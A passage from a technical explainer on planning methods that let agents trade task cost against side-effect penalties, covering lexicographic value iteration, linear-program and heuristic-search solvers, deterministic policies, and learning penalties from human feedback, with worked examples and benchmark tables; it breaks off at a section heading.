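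At that distance the robot may never finish. Going to the goal from 37 moves away has a discounted cost of 17.0, while moving back and forth forever between 37 and 38 moves away has one of 20. The rise of 3 is within the slack of 6, and each step away from the goal has a loss of about 0.29. If every path to the goal crosses a rug and the floor where the robot started is bare, step 4 will make the robot go back and forth. The safe η limits the discounted cost but does not ensure that the robot completes the task.

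### How far LVI can fall short

Miura and colleagues report that policies found with local slack can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, a result they credit to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein's *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015). The four routes show how. If A's penalty were 20 million instead of 20, LVI with η = 0.3 would still choose A, even though D is harmless and within the total slack. The gap between them grows without limit as A's penalty increases.

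LVI also returns only deterministic policies, so even with a local slack of 4 it picks route C and can't mix B and D. It can't always find the best deterministic policy either. Pineda and colleagues showed that finding that policy is NP-hard, whereas LVI with a single ranking needs just one round of value iteration per objective.

Miura and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing LVI with methods that compute optimal randomized policies for the slack as the model defines it. In one test, a vehicle searches a grid for a survivor and takes her to safety, with time ranked first and fuel second. As they raised η, the costs of LVI's policies jumped, while the optimal policies gave finer trade-offs between time and fuel. Once both kinds of slack were large enough, the two approaches found the same lowest fuel cost.

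The jumps occur because η acts as a threshold. Nothing changes until η reaches the loss of some action, which then becomes available in every state where it has the same loss, as at the ten doorways. A randomized policy can instead take a detour slightly more often as the slack grows.

The other tests showed smaller differences. One was a racing-car problem with three costs: time, changes of velocity and entering unsafe locations. On one track, LVI failed to give up time to improve the other two costs, but those costs were still not much different from the optimal policies'. On two other tracks, the costs were similar overall, though LVI's fluctuated more. Results were similar in a route-planning problem for hybrid cars. These comparisons plot η and δ on the same scale, although a given number is a stricter limit on total loss than on loss per choice. They show how each method responds to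 its own setting, but not how LVI performs with the safe η, which would be zero in these undiscounted problems.

### Convergence

LVI always converges when every state ranks the objectives in the same order. If two guesses at the costs differ by at most d in any state, one sweep of value iteration leaves them differing by at most γd, because the guesses enter the calculation only through the discounted cost of the next state. Repeated sweeps therefore bring every guess to the same values. At γ = 0.95, 135 sweeps reduce the error to less than a thousandth of its initial size. This argument still holds with slack, because LVI fixes the permitted actions before it starts on the next objective.

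In practice the algorithm stops when no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ in a sweep, which puts every value within ε of the true one. A computed loss can then be wrong by up to about 2ε, so LVI may keep or remove an action near the threshold by mistake. With ε = 0.01, an error of up to about 0.02 hardly matters when η is 0.3, but it is larger than the safe η of 0.006 at γ = 0.999.

The general LMDP allows different rankings in different groups of states, and convergence then requires an extra assumption. LVI solves one group by its own ranking while holding the values outside it fixed, moves on to the next group, and repeats the cycle until the values stop changing. Each group converges while the others are fixed, but a later change in another group can alter its values again. Wray and colleagues prove that LVI reaches a unique solution if the group with the largest error converges first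 and then stays fixed. They suggest that this condition can hold in problems with goal states, where the groups without the goal depend on the group that contains it. It would also hold in a driving problem where an attentive driver may tire but never recovers, since the values for the tired driver would not depend on those for the attentive one.

They also describe the solution as a game. Each group is a player that chooses the actions in its own states, and its payoff stops improving once its result is within the slack. At the solution, no group can gain by changing only its own actions. Side-effect planning has a single ranking, so it doesn't need the extra assumption or the game.

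### Tests on road maps

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on the semi-autonomous car, using OpenStreetMap data for parts of ten American cities. A state records the previous and current intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the planner chooses the next road and, if its speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour, whether to switch on self-driving. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1. The first cost is the time on each road plus 5 seconds for lights, turns and traffic. The second, fatigue, grows with time on the road when a tired driver is driving manually, and is otherwise a negligible constant.

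Time ranks first only while the driver is attentive, and the slack is 10 seconds of expected travel time. At γ = 0.95, the safe formula would reduce those 10 seconds to half a second per choice, a tenth of the time the model adds for passing an intersection. On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the resulting policy took a more direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer one, with the car driving itself, when the driver was tired. The designers wanted this behaviour, but it follows largely from the two rankings, so it is little evidence of what the slack contributed.

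The main measurements compare the computing time of LVI with that of value iteration on a weighted sum of the two costs, a simpler method that can't always produce the policy LVI finds. The last column gives the time for LVI on a graphics processor (GPU), which updates many states at once.

| City | States | Weighted sum (s) | LVI (s) | LVI on a GPU (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
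| Denver | 616 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Baltimore | 676 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| Pittsburgh | 864 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 7.9 |
| Seattle | 1,168 | 29.2 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York City | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

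In six cities LVI took between 2 and 2.6 times as long as the weighted sum, roughly as expected from solving two objectives instead of one. In Austin it took more than four times as long, and in the three slowest problems only about a tenth longer. The GPU was slightly slower than the CPU for Chicago, where there was little to gain, but about 30 times faster for Boston and New York. The weighted sum could run on a GPU too, so the last column is not a reason to prefer LVI to weights. The absolute times were measured on a 2015 laptop. The table shows that ranking the objectives takes little extra computation, but it does not compare the results with the best policy that a 10-second slack allows.

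### Uncertain states and worst-case costs

*Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extends LVI to *partially observable* MDPs, where the agent has only incomplete or noisy observations of the state. The agent plans from a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. LVI then computes an action's loss at each belief instead of each state, and the same formula, η = (1 − γ)δ, keeps the total rise within δ from every belief. Slack matters even more here because two actions rarely have exactly equal values at a belief, so without slack the second objective would usually have no influence.

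There are infinitely many beliefs, and practical solvers calculate values only at a selected set of them. This introduces an error that may cause the planner to keep an action it should have removed. Wray and Zilberstein compensate by reducing the local slack to

η = max{0, (1 − γ)δ − ρd/(1 − γ)},

where ρ is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step, and d is the distance from the selected set to the belief furthest from it, measured by adding up the differences in probability.

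With γ = 0.95, δ = 6 and ρ = 1, the correction gives η = 0.3 − 20d, which is positive only if d is below 0.015. If the only unknown is whether the driver is tired, the planner needs at least 67 evenly spaced beliefs about the driver for every visible situation to use any slack. The road tests used an average of five. Calculating d exactly takes a lot of work, so Wray and Zilberstein use an estimate based on the selected beliefs instead, which gives a larger η and a weaker guarantee.

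Their tests again used road maps of the ten cities, now with a monitor that judged the driver's condition correctly 75% of the time. The car's plan favored different roads when the estimated probability that the driver was tired was 0.8 rather than 0.2. For Seattle, with 432 states, an ordinary processor took 497 seconds to plan 10 steps ahead, while a GPU planned 500 steps in 48 seconds. Wray and Zilberstein acknowledge that part of that difference comes from how the two programs stored their data.

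*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* presents a different extension, in which the highest-priority objective is the largest single-step cost of a run instead of the total cost. Its planner works much like LVI. In each state, which includes the largest cost so far, it keeps every action whose value is within a small tolerance of the best value, then minimizes the next objective over those actions.

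Besides local slack, minimizing the worst step cost can also cause endless wandering. Once a robot has taken a step that costs 30, further steps that cost 30 or less don't raise its worst cost, so it can keep circling without penalty. The method therefore sets a maximum number of steps, 200 in the first test, and adds a penalty of a million for not reaching the goal in time. In that test, most steps on a grid cost 20, and the robot had to pass through one of two gateway cells, which cost 90 and 30. It chose the 30-cost gateway and entered it several times, since only the first entry raised its worst cost. A second test added travel cost as a lower-ranked objective and a list of places to visit in order, and the robot used the same gateway.

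The method has no formula for converting a total slack into the tolerance, but one follows from the step limit. The rise in the first objective is again the expected sum of the losses along the way, but without discounting, so a tolerance of ε over at most 200 steps allows a rise of at most 200ε. A tolerance of 0.03 would therefore keep the total rise within 6.

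## Enforcing the slack from the start state: linear programs and heuristic search

To apply the slack δ to a whole task, a planner has to add up a policy's losses across states. It can do this with the *occupation measure* x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Each use of a in s adds the same cost, so a policy's task cost is the sum of x(s, a)C₁(s, a) over all states and actions, and its side-effect penalty is the sum of x(s, a)C₂(s, a). Both sums are linear in x, so limiting the task cost to V₁* + δ takes one linear constraint, however many states the model has.

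### The linear program

The numbers x(s, a) can't be chosen freely, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. Let out(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over the actions in s, and let in(s) be the expected number of arrivals, which is the sum of x(s′, a′)T(s′, a′, s) over all states s′ and actions a′. For an undiscounted task that ends at a goal, Miura and colleagues find the lowest task cost by minimizing Σ x(s, a)C₁(s, a) under these constraints:

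- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.
- out(s₀) − in(s₀) = 1 at the start state.
- out(s) − in(s) = 0 at every other state except the goals.
- The sum of in(s) over the goal states is 1.

The constraints describe a flow in which one unit enters at the start state, splits wherever the agent randomizes between actions or an action has several possible outcomes, and must all reach a goal. Suppose the task is a single push that succeeds with probability 0.8. If the flow out of the start state is x, the flow back into it is 0.2x, because a failed push leaves the robot in the same state. The start constraint gives x − 0.2x = 1, so x = 1.25, which is the expected number of pushes found earlier.

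The last constraint rules out the robot that goes back and forth on a bare floor forever, because its unit of flow would never arrive. In a discounted problem, the flow constraints become out(s) − γ in(s) = 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere. The constraint on arrivals disappears, so the program again allows policies that never finish.

A solution gives the policy directly. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a)/out(s). If out(s) is 0, the agent never reaches s, so its action there doesn't matter. In the example where the door is closed one day in ten, the robot must then either cross the rug or make a 60-minute detour. If the slack is 3 minutes and nothing else uses it, the solution has x = 0.05 for the detour, because 0.05 × 60 = 3. The robot finds the door closed 0.1 times per run on average, so when it does, it takes the detour with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

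### Two solves for two objectives

The planner runs the program twice. The first run finds V₁*. The second keeps the flow constraints, adds the constraint Σ x(s, a)C₁(s, a) ≤ V₁* + δ, and minimizes Σ x(s, a)C₂(s, a).

For the four routes, write x_A, x_B, x_C and x_D for the occupation measures of the four choices at the start. They must be non-negative and add up to 1. The first run minimizes 10x_A + 12x_B + 14x_C + 16x_D, which gives x_A = 1 and V₁* = 10. At δ = 4, the second run is:

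minimize 20x_A + 5x_B + 4x_C

subject to 10x_A + 12x_B + 14x_C + 16x_D ≤ 14.

The solution is the mixture found earlier, x_B = x_D = 1/2, with a penalty of 2.5. Since out(s₀) = 1, the robot picks B and D with probability 1/2 each.

Adding 1.25 points to the penalty for each unit of time shows that no policy does better. The totals are 32.5 for A, 20 for B, 21.5 for C and 20 for D, so every policy, random or not, has a total of at least 20. If a policy takes at most 14 units of time, time adds at most 17.5 points to its total, so its penalty is at least 2.5.

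The linear program also works on the ten-doorway example, where LVI fails. With δ = 6, it takes three detours, which use up the slack exactly. With δ = 7, it can take a fourth detour with probability 1/2, which lowers the penalty from 105 to 97.5.

Pineda and colleagues published this method in 2015 for any number of objectives, and Miura and colleagues call it *CM-Map*. It computes V₁* to V_k* in turn, adding the limit V_i ≤ V_i* + δ_i after each solve. The last solve returns the policy. If each solve is exact, the result is also exact and meets every limit, including the one on the second objective that LVI can miss.

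With only two solves, the planner may waste time. The second program minimizes the penalty but not the task cost, so its solution may use any remaining slack on needless actions, such as driving the robot around a floor that is already clean. A designer can prevent this by adding the task cost again as a third objective, with no slack on the penalty. The third solve then picks the fastest of the least harmful policies.

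### Why slack needs more than pruning

Strict lexicographic problems, which allow no slack, can be solved with less computation. Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, describe the same series of constrained problems for this case but object that each one requires searching the whole set of policies again. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they instead work backwards from the last step. In each state, they keep the actions that tie for best on the first objective, then those among them that tie for best on the second, and so on. One pass yields an optimal deterministic policy.

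Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, also remove actions. In their example, a robot on a frozen lake slips sideways on one move in five and must reach a target without falling into a hole. Storm, a standard program for analysing MDPs, returned a policy that had the highest possible chance of success but took 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same chance took 34. They remove every action that no policy with the highest chance of success uses, then run Storm again to minimize the number of steps. They also adjust the second objective to exclude policies built from remaining actions that make no progress when combined, such as a move that leaves the robot where it is.

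Removing actions state by state no longer works when the slack on the whole task is positive, because this method, like LVI, doesn't track the total loss.

### Searching only part of the state space

The program needs a variable for every action in every state and a flow constraint for every state. One of Miura and colleagues' racetracks has 74,636 states and nine actions, so its program can have up to about 670,000 variables, even though most of those states are irrelevant to driving sensibly from start to finish.

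*Heuristic search* avoids building the whole model by using a lower bound on the remaining cost from each state. For a robot, the distance to the goal divided by its top speed is a lower bound on time. Zero is always a lower bound on a non-negative penalty. Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, introduced an algorithm of this type, *I-dual*, for problems with limits on expected costs. It starts with only the start state and repeats two steps:

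1. Solve the linear program for the states generated so far. Each state at the edge of this set counts as a temporary goal, and the lower bounds from there on count towards both the objective and the limits.
2. Expand every edge state that receives flow, by adding its actions and the states to which they lead.

I-dual stops when no flow reaches the edge of the partial problem. Because the lower bounds never overestimate a cost, the best solution to the partial problem costs no more than the best solution to the full one. If that solution doesn't reach the edge, it uses only actual costs, not estimates, so no policy in the full problem can beat it.

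Suppose that the lower bounds for the four routes are exact on time and zero on penalty, that ties go to the faster route, and that a fifth route, E, takes 50 units of time. At δ = 4, I-dual first tries A, expands it and finds a penalty of 20. It then tries B and C, and finds penalties of 5 and 4. Next it tries an equal mixture of B and D, with an estimated penalty of 2.5. Expanding D confirms the estimate, so the search stops. It never expands E, because a mixture of B and E could use E only about one time in twenty within the limit, and its average penalty would be about 4.7 even if E's penalty were 0.

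The search had to expand all four of the other routes here, because a lower bound of zero makes every unexplored route appear to have no penalty. Better bounds on the penalty would save work. Miura and colleagues obtain them from the first solve, which has no limits and so can use an ordinary search algorithm for one objective. They tried *LRTDP*, which improves its cost estimates along repeated simulated runs from the start, and *LAO\**, which repeatedly extends its best partial plan. They modified both algorithms so that updating the bound on the first objective in a state also updates the bounds on the others. I-dual can use these bounds in the later solves, because adding a limit cannot lower a minimum. The method requires all costs to be non-negative.

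LRTDP and LAO* stop once their estimates are within a small error ε, so the computed V₁* may be slightly too low and the agent may lose up to ε of its slack. This did not affect the results in Miura and colleagues' tests. But with δ = 0, any underestimate would set a limit that no policy can meet, so a designer who wants the strict order should set δ to at least ε.

### Run times

The racetrack tests had three ranked costs and therefore two slacks. With both slacks set to 0.1, the methods took these times and generated these numbers of states:

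| Track | Full linear program | I-dual | LRTDP, then I-dual | LAO*, then I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 361.8 s, 74,636 states | 22.6 s, 3,766 | 45.5 s, 2,096 | 26.4 s, 1,952 |
| sym | 57.9 s, 61,862 states | 378.7 s, 9,184 | 78.8 s, 3,354 | 45.2 s, 3,161 |
| track1 | 54.2 s, 14,270 states | 160.0 s, 8,268 | 65.7 s, 7,397 | 53.0 s, 7,039 |

On the blank track, the LAO* variant was about 14 times as fast as the full program, and plain I-dual was slightly faster than the variant. On the sym track, plain I-dual generated only a seventh of the states but took more than six times as long as the full program, because it solves a new linear program in every round. On track1, all the search methods generated about half of the states or more, and the fastest beat the full program by only about a second.

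The size of the slack also affected solution times. With both slacks at 5, the LAO* variant solved track1 in 17.7 seconds, while the full program took 159.3 seconds. The full program also slowed down on the blank track, from 361.8 to 883.5 seconds, although the number of states was the same.

Search made the largest difference in the rescue problems. On a 5 × 5 grid where half the locations might hold an undiscovered survivor, the model has about 88 million states. The full program solved no instances on grids of this size within an hour and 2 GB of memory. With the known survivor three cells away and a slack of 0.1, the LRTDP variant solved 28 of 30. On the instances that all the search variants solved, it averaged 135 seconds and about 3,300 states. It solved 21 of 30 when the known survivor was four cells away and three quarters of the locations were uncertain. In route planning for a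 hybrid car between Amherst and Northampton, the full program took 195 seconds and the search methods took 67 to 83.

None of these problems involved learned side-effect penalties, but the results suggest that heuristic search will help a household robot if the slack and the lower bounds limit the search to a small part of the house, and that it may slow planning if detours through most rooms remain plausible.

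### A solver that searches over weights

Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, take a different approach with their algorithm CARL. It adds λ points to the penalty for each unit of task cost, as in the check with 1.25 points above, and solves the resulting problem without the limit on task cost. Subtracting λ(V₁* + δ) from the answer gives a lower bound on the best penalty achievable within the limit, because the points added for any policy within the limit total at most λ(V₁* + δ). CARL looks for the λ that gives the highest lower bound.

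For the four routes at δ = 4, the limit is 14. A search for λ that starts between 0 and 10 goes as follows.

| λ | Best route | Its time minus the limit | Lower bound on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | +2 | 0 |
| 10 | A | −4 | −20 |
| 3.33 | B | −2 | −1.67 |
| 1.25 | B and D | −2 and +2 | 2.5 |

λ has to rise if the best route is too slow and fall if the route has time to spare. Each route's lower bound is a straight line in λ, here 2λ for D and 20 − 4λ for A. CARL next tries the value where the two lines cross, which is 3.33. At that value, B replaces A. The lines for B and D cross at 1.25, where both routes are optimal. Neither has an expected time of exactly 14, but an equal mixture of the two does. CARL finds this mixture by solving the flow constraints for the tied actions alone, which is a much smaller problem than the full program.

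Schmalz and Trevizan compared CARL with I-dual and a successor to it on 1,290 benchmark instances, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. CARL solved 1,264, and the older methods solved 808. Where every method solved all the instances, CARL was on average ten times as fast as the strongest of the older ones. It needed an average of 6.7 weighted problems per instance and never more than 30. On 5 × 5 rescue grids with the survivor four cells away and three quarters of the locations uncertain, it solved all 30 instances, while the older methods solved 6 to 8.

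CARL did worse than I-dual when many limits interacted, as in problems with one elevator and separate limits on each passenger's waiting and travelling time. This was partly because CARL adjusts one weight at a time and can get stuck. It then switches to a slower method that always converges if given enough time, but sometimes ran out of it. CARL was also slower on printing problems that allowed very few component failures, because its lower bounds ignore the limits. A task with one side-effect penalty has a single limit, and in that case adjusting one weight always succeeds.

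CARL assumes that every step has a positive cost on the objective being minimized, but a side-effect penalty is zero at most steps. At λ = 0, a robot could circle on a bare floor without adding to its total cost. A designer can satisfy the assumption by adding a small time cost to the penalty. Adding 0.001 per unit of time raises the penalty of any policy within a time limit of 14 by at most 0.014.

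### When the policy must be deterministic

A randomized policy can be hard to accept even when its average results are good. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan give several reasons for wanting a deterministic one. Aviation rules may forbid random decisions, leaving a medical decision to chance raises ethical problems, and agents that act at random are hard to coordinate. They also cite accountability and, like Miura and colleagues, the need for people to understand what the agent will do.

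They illustrate this drawback with three ways of making a journey, where the planner minimizes the money spent and may use at most 5 each of fuel and time.

| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best random policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average it costs 2.6 and meets both limits, but every slow journey breaks the time limit and every fast one breaks the fuel limit. Going at medium speed costs 7 and meets both limits every time.

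Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single limit, a result that Miura and colleagues trace to work by Feinberg in 2000. A variation on the doorways example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the slack is 6 and there are three possible detours. The first takes 4 units of time and saves 24 points, and the other two take 3 units and save 15 points each. A randomized policy can always take the first detour, which saves the most per unit of time, and use the remaining 2 units of slack by taking one of the others two times in three. It saves 34 points on average.

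A deterministic policy has to either take a detour completely or skip it. If it takes the first detour, it saves 24 points and has no time for another, while the other two together save 30. The planner therefore has to compare combinations of detours, and with 30 doorways there are more than a billion. This is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard, so a method that quickly found the best deterministic policy in every MDP would also quickly solve every knapsack problem.

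The linear program can express the restriction if it includes a 0-or-1 variable for each action in each state, with at most one variable per state set to 1. The constraint x(s, a) ≤ M times that variable then prevents the agent from using any action whose variable is 0. The constant M must be at least the expected number of times the best policy uses any action in a state. With M = 1, the program would exclude a push that succeeds with probability 0.8, because the expected number of pushes, x, is 1.25. If M is far too large, rounding errors can allow a forbidden action to have a small positive x. Schmalz and Trevizan give ways to choose M and a version that doesn't need it, and they combine both with heuristic search.

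They compared these programs with an algorithm that Hong and Williams published in 2023. It starts with the same search for λ as CARL, then goes through the deterministic policies in order of weighted cost until no remaining policy can improve on the best one found. For the four routes at λ = 1.25, it finds B, which is within the limit and has a penalty of 5, and D, which is too slow. C comes next, with a penalty of 4 and a weighted cost of 21.5. Subtracting λ times the limit, which is 17.5, from that weighted cost shows that no later policy within the limit can have a penalty below 4. C is therefore the best single route, and the algorithm stops before considering A.

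In the rescue problems, which have one limit, Hong and Williams's algorithm solved 109 of 120 instances, and the better of the two versions using integer variables solved 26. Integer variables worked better where several limits were hard to meet together. In one printing problem with limits on both component failures and the use of a component, they solved all 30 instances and Hong and Williams's algorithm solved none. A planner with one task and one side-effect penalty has one limit, as in the rescue problems, though the rescue results come from a single type of problem.

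Near-optimal deterministic policies are easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation scheme that handles limits on expected cost. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the requested accuracy.

According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, with two or more limits it is NP-hard to find any deterministic policy that meets them, even a poor one. CM-Map avoids this difficulty if every solve considers only deterministic policies, because the best policy from one solve always meets the limits of the next. This is not guaranteed if the earlier solves allow random policies. For the four routes at δ₁ = 4, for example, the lowest penalty of a random policy is 2.5, so with δ₂ = 0 no single route would qualify for the third solve.

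## Learning the side-effect penalty from feedback

The planners described so far take the penalty C₂(s, a) as given, but a newly deployed agent still has to learn it. In the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, this takes three steps:

1. The agent collects examples, each consisting of a state, an action and a penalty.
2. A statistical model learns from the examples to predict a penalty for every state and action.
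3. The planner solves the augmented MDP with the predicted penalties and a slack of δ.

The agent can learn from feedback to avoid harm that it can't detect itself. For example, a robot with no dirt sensor can learn to go around the rug if someone tells it that pushing the box there was wrong. The examples it learns from can come from a person or from its own trials. Each source has its own biases, and Saisubramanian and colleagues reported in 2020 that these influence which side effects the agent identifies.

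### Feedback from people

A *random query* gives the agent the most exact information. The agent picks a state and an action at random, never the same pair twice, and a person replies with the penalty. The learned penalties approach the true ones as the number of queries grows. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal case. Few owners could give an exact penalty for pushing a box one cell east from the middle of the living room, and a wrong number would enter C₂ directly.

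Other kinds of feedback only require people to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The agent records a penalty of 0 for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty k for an unacceptable one. In the experiments, k was the highest penalty in the problem.

With *approval*, the agent again picks states and actions at random, and the person accepts or rejects each action. Under strict approval, the person rejects every harmful action, so the agent can't distinguish a faint mark from a ruined rug. Under lenient approval, the person rejects only severe harm, so the agent records mild harm as no harm. People may also find single actions hard to judge, because one action shows little about the agent's overall behaviour.

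With *corrections*, the agent follows its fastest policy while a person watches. When the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the agent and name a better action, and the agent continues until it reaches the goal or the person stops it again. The agent then records k for every action in that state except the one the person named. A single interruption labels all the actions in a state, but some of the labels may be wrong. If three of four moves are harmless and the person names one of them, the agent treats the other two as harmful. If all four do harm, the person names the least harmful, and the agent records 0 for it. Corrections also require someone to watch the agent constantly.

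With *demonstrations*, a person performs the whole task a few times. In each state on the demonstrated path, the agent compares the person's action with its own choice and records k for its choice if the two differ, or 0 if they match. But people can differ from the agent for reasons unrelated to harm. On the open grid with 35 shortest paths, a person may start by going north where the agent would go east, and the agent then records harm for going east even though the floor is bare. The agent also learns nothing about states that the person never visits. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people may underemphasize a feature because demonstrating it is mentally or physically demanding, which leaves the learned reward ambiguous.

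How much an error matters depends on the slack. In the results below, the four routes again have true penalties of 20, 5, 4 and 0, and each route is one action at the start state, so k = 20. Suppose that a lenient person rejects only A, that the person who corrects or demonstrates always uses D, and that the model predicts 0 for any route without a label. Suppose also that the planner may choose only single routes and takes the faster one in a tie.

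| Feedback | Learned penalties of A, B, C, D | Choice at δ = 4 | Its true penalty | Choice at δ = 6 | Its true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 20, 5, 4, 0 | C | 4 | D | 0 |
| Strict approval | 20, 20, 20, 0 | A | 20 | D | 0 |
| Lenient approval | 20, 0, 0, 0 | B | 5 | B | 5 |
| Correction | 20, 20, 20, 0 | A | 20 | D | 0 |
| Demonstration | 20, 0, 0, 0 | B | 5 | B | 5 |

Strict approval works perfectly when the slack allows a harmless route. When it doesn't, A, B and C look equally bad, and the robot takes the fastest and worst of them. Lenient approval prevents the worst outcome at both slack values but gives the robot no reason to use more than 2 units of slack. These errors are larger in this example than in the box-pushing problem, where k applies to each step and a route that crosses four cells of rug still looks worse than one that crosses two.

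### Learning by trial

An agent can also learn from its own mistakes in practice runs. At each step, it takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise follows its fastest policy, then receives the exact penalty for that action. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which they call conservative, moderate and radical exploration. The agent uses these runs only to learn C₂, and the planner then computes the final policy as usual.

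The agent has to cause a side effect like this to learn about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend using a simulator or human feedback where real trials would be dangerous, as with cars. But someone must program the harm and its penalty into the simulator, and a designer who overlooked the rug when writing the robot's model will probably overlook it in the simulator too.

More randomness did not make the agent explore much more widely. In the driving problem, the agent stayed in a small region at all three rates, probably around the fastest route, while random queries covered much more of the state space. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this narrow coverage is often enough, because the states near the fastest route tend to be the ones that matter for the task.

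Slack makes this argument less convincing. Once the robot has learned that the rug is a problem, the planner sends it elsewhere, perhaps over a surface for which it has no examples. The model then predicts a penalty based on the surfaces in its training data. If it predicts 0 for a polished wooden floor that the box scratches, the new plan scratches the floor instead of dirtying the rug. The robot can learn this only from further feedback, so one pass through the three steps may not be enough.

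### Fitting the model

Saisubramanian and colleagues predict penalties with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples. They choose the settings with the smallest mean squared error in *three-fold cross-validation*, which splits the examples into three parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other two. They note that any other regression method would also work.

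In the box-pushing problem, the forest's only features are whether the robot is pushing the box and the surface type of its current cell. The forest ignores the cell's coordinates, so what the robot learns about a rug in one place applies to the same kind of rug everywhere. With three surface types, these features have six combinations. In the driving problem, the features are speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby, which allow at most eight combinations. The agent therefore has far less to learn than a household robot that must recognize a rug in a camera image.

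### Box-pushing and driving experiments

Both problems used 15 × 15 grids with five layouts each. Each move has a cost of 1 when driving fast and 2 when driving slowly. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby, and driving slowly has none. An oracle with access to the true penalties took the place of the person. The number of queries went up to 7,000, and all results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution.

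The planner used a version of LAO* adapted to ranked objectives, with just enough slack to allow a harmless policy where one existed. For comparison, Saisubramanian and colleagues included one agent that knew the true penalties from the start and another that never learned about side effects and always took the fastest route. They also tested a weighted penalty.

When the harm was avoidable, corrections needed the fewest examples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 queries. They need so many partly because important situations can be rare. If one state–action pair in a hundred involves a puddle with a pedestrian nearby, 500 random queries will include about five such pairs. At five seconds per answer, 500 queries would take a person about 42 minutes, and 7,000 would take almost ten hours.

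Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no learning, but they did not always reduce the harm to its minimum, however many the agent received. They contained too few examples of harmful actions and did not distinguish mild harm from severe. Sometimes the demonstrated route also took longer than the slack allowed, so the agent knew a harmless route but could not take it. Exploration reduced the harm after a reasonable number of runs at all three rates.

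To test unavoidable harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues changed the box-pushing layouts so that every path to the goal crossed a surface that the box would damage. No amount of slack could then eliminate the harm, so they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, since the avoidable cases typically needed no more than that. They did not repeat this test for driving, where a slow car never splashes anyone.

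Most kinds of human feedback worked about as well as before. Strict approval did worse because, as in the four-route example at δ = 4, the agent has to identify the least harmful route when every available route does some harm. Suppose one route crosses three mildly affected cells and another crosses two severely affected ones. The true penalties are 15 and 20, but with k = 10 the agent learns a penalty of 10 for each of these cells. The totals become 30 and 20, so it takes the more harmful route.

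Demonstrations, the weakest source of feedback in the avoidable case, now matched the others. This may be because the demonstrator has already compared the possible routes. The agent learns that its own route differs from the least harmful one, even though it never learns how severe each kind of harm is.

These results show that the method works when the answers are correct and the penalty depends on a few known features, but not how well it works with owners who are inconsistent, distracted or unwilling to answer hundreds of questions.

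### When the state lacks the relevant feature

The method also needs the agent's states to include features that correlate with the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues make this assumption in their first short account, although the states need not describe the world perfectly. A designer who cares only about moving a box may leave out the surface type, since it doesn't affect how long the task takes. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their 2022 tests with such reduced states, so that the box-pushing agent could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, and the driving agent only from its speed. Both became worse at avoiding side effects, whether they learned from people or by exploring.

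In the box-pushing example, suppose that a fifth of all pushes in the training examples have a penalty of 10, another fifth have a penalty of 5, and the rest have none. Without the surface type, the forest predicts the average, 10/5 + 5/5 = 3, for every push. If each unit of time on the four routes is one push, the learned penalties are 30 for A, 36 for B, 42 for C and 48 for D. Route A then has the lowest learned penalty as well as the shortest time, so the planner chooses it at every slack. More examples would not correct this, because the forest would still predict the average.

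The driving agent can still learn something useful, that speed is harmful on average, but it has to slow down without knowing where the puddles are. On a route of 20 moves with 3 puddles, an agent that recognizes puddles needs a slack of 3 to pass them all slowly. With the same slack, an agent that can't recognize them slows down on 3 arbitrary moves, which include 0.45 puddles on average. To avoid every splash, it has to drive slowly all the way, which takes a slack of 20.

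Adding the robot's coordinates to the features would partly fix this. The robot could then learn which cells in a given room are harmful, even if it can't recognize a rug. But it would have to relearn them in every new room, and what it had learned would be wrong once someone moved the rug.

### Choosing what to ask

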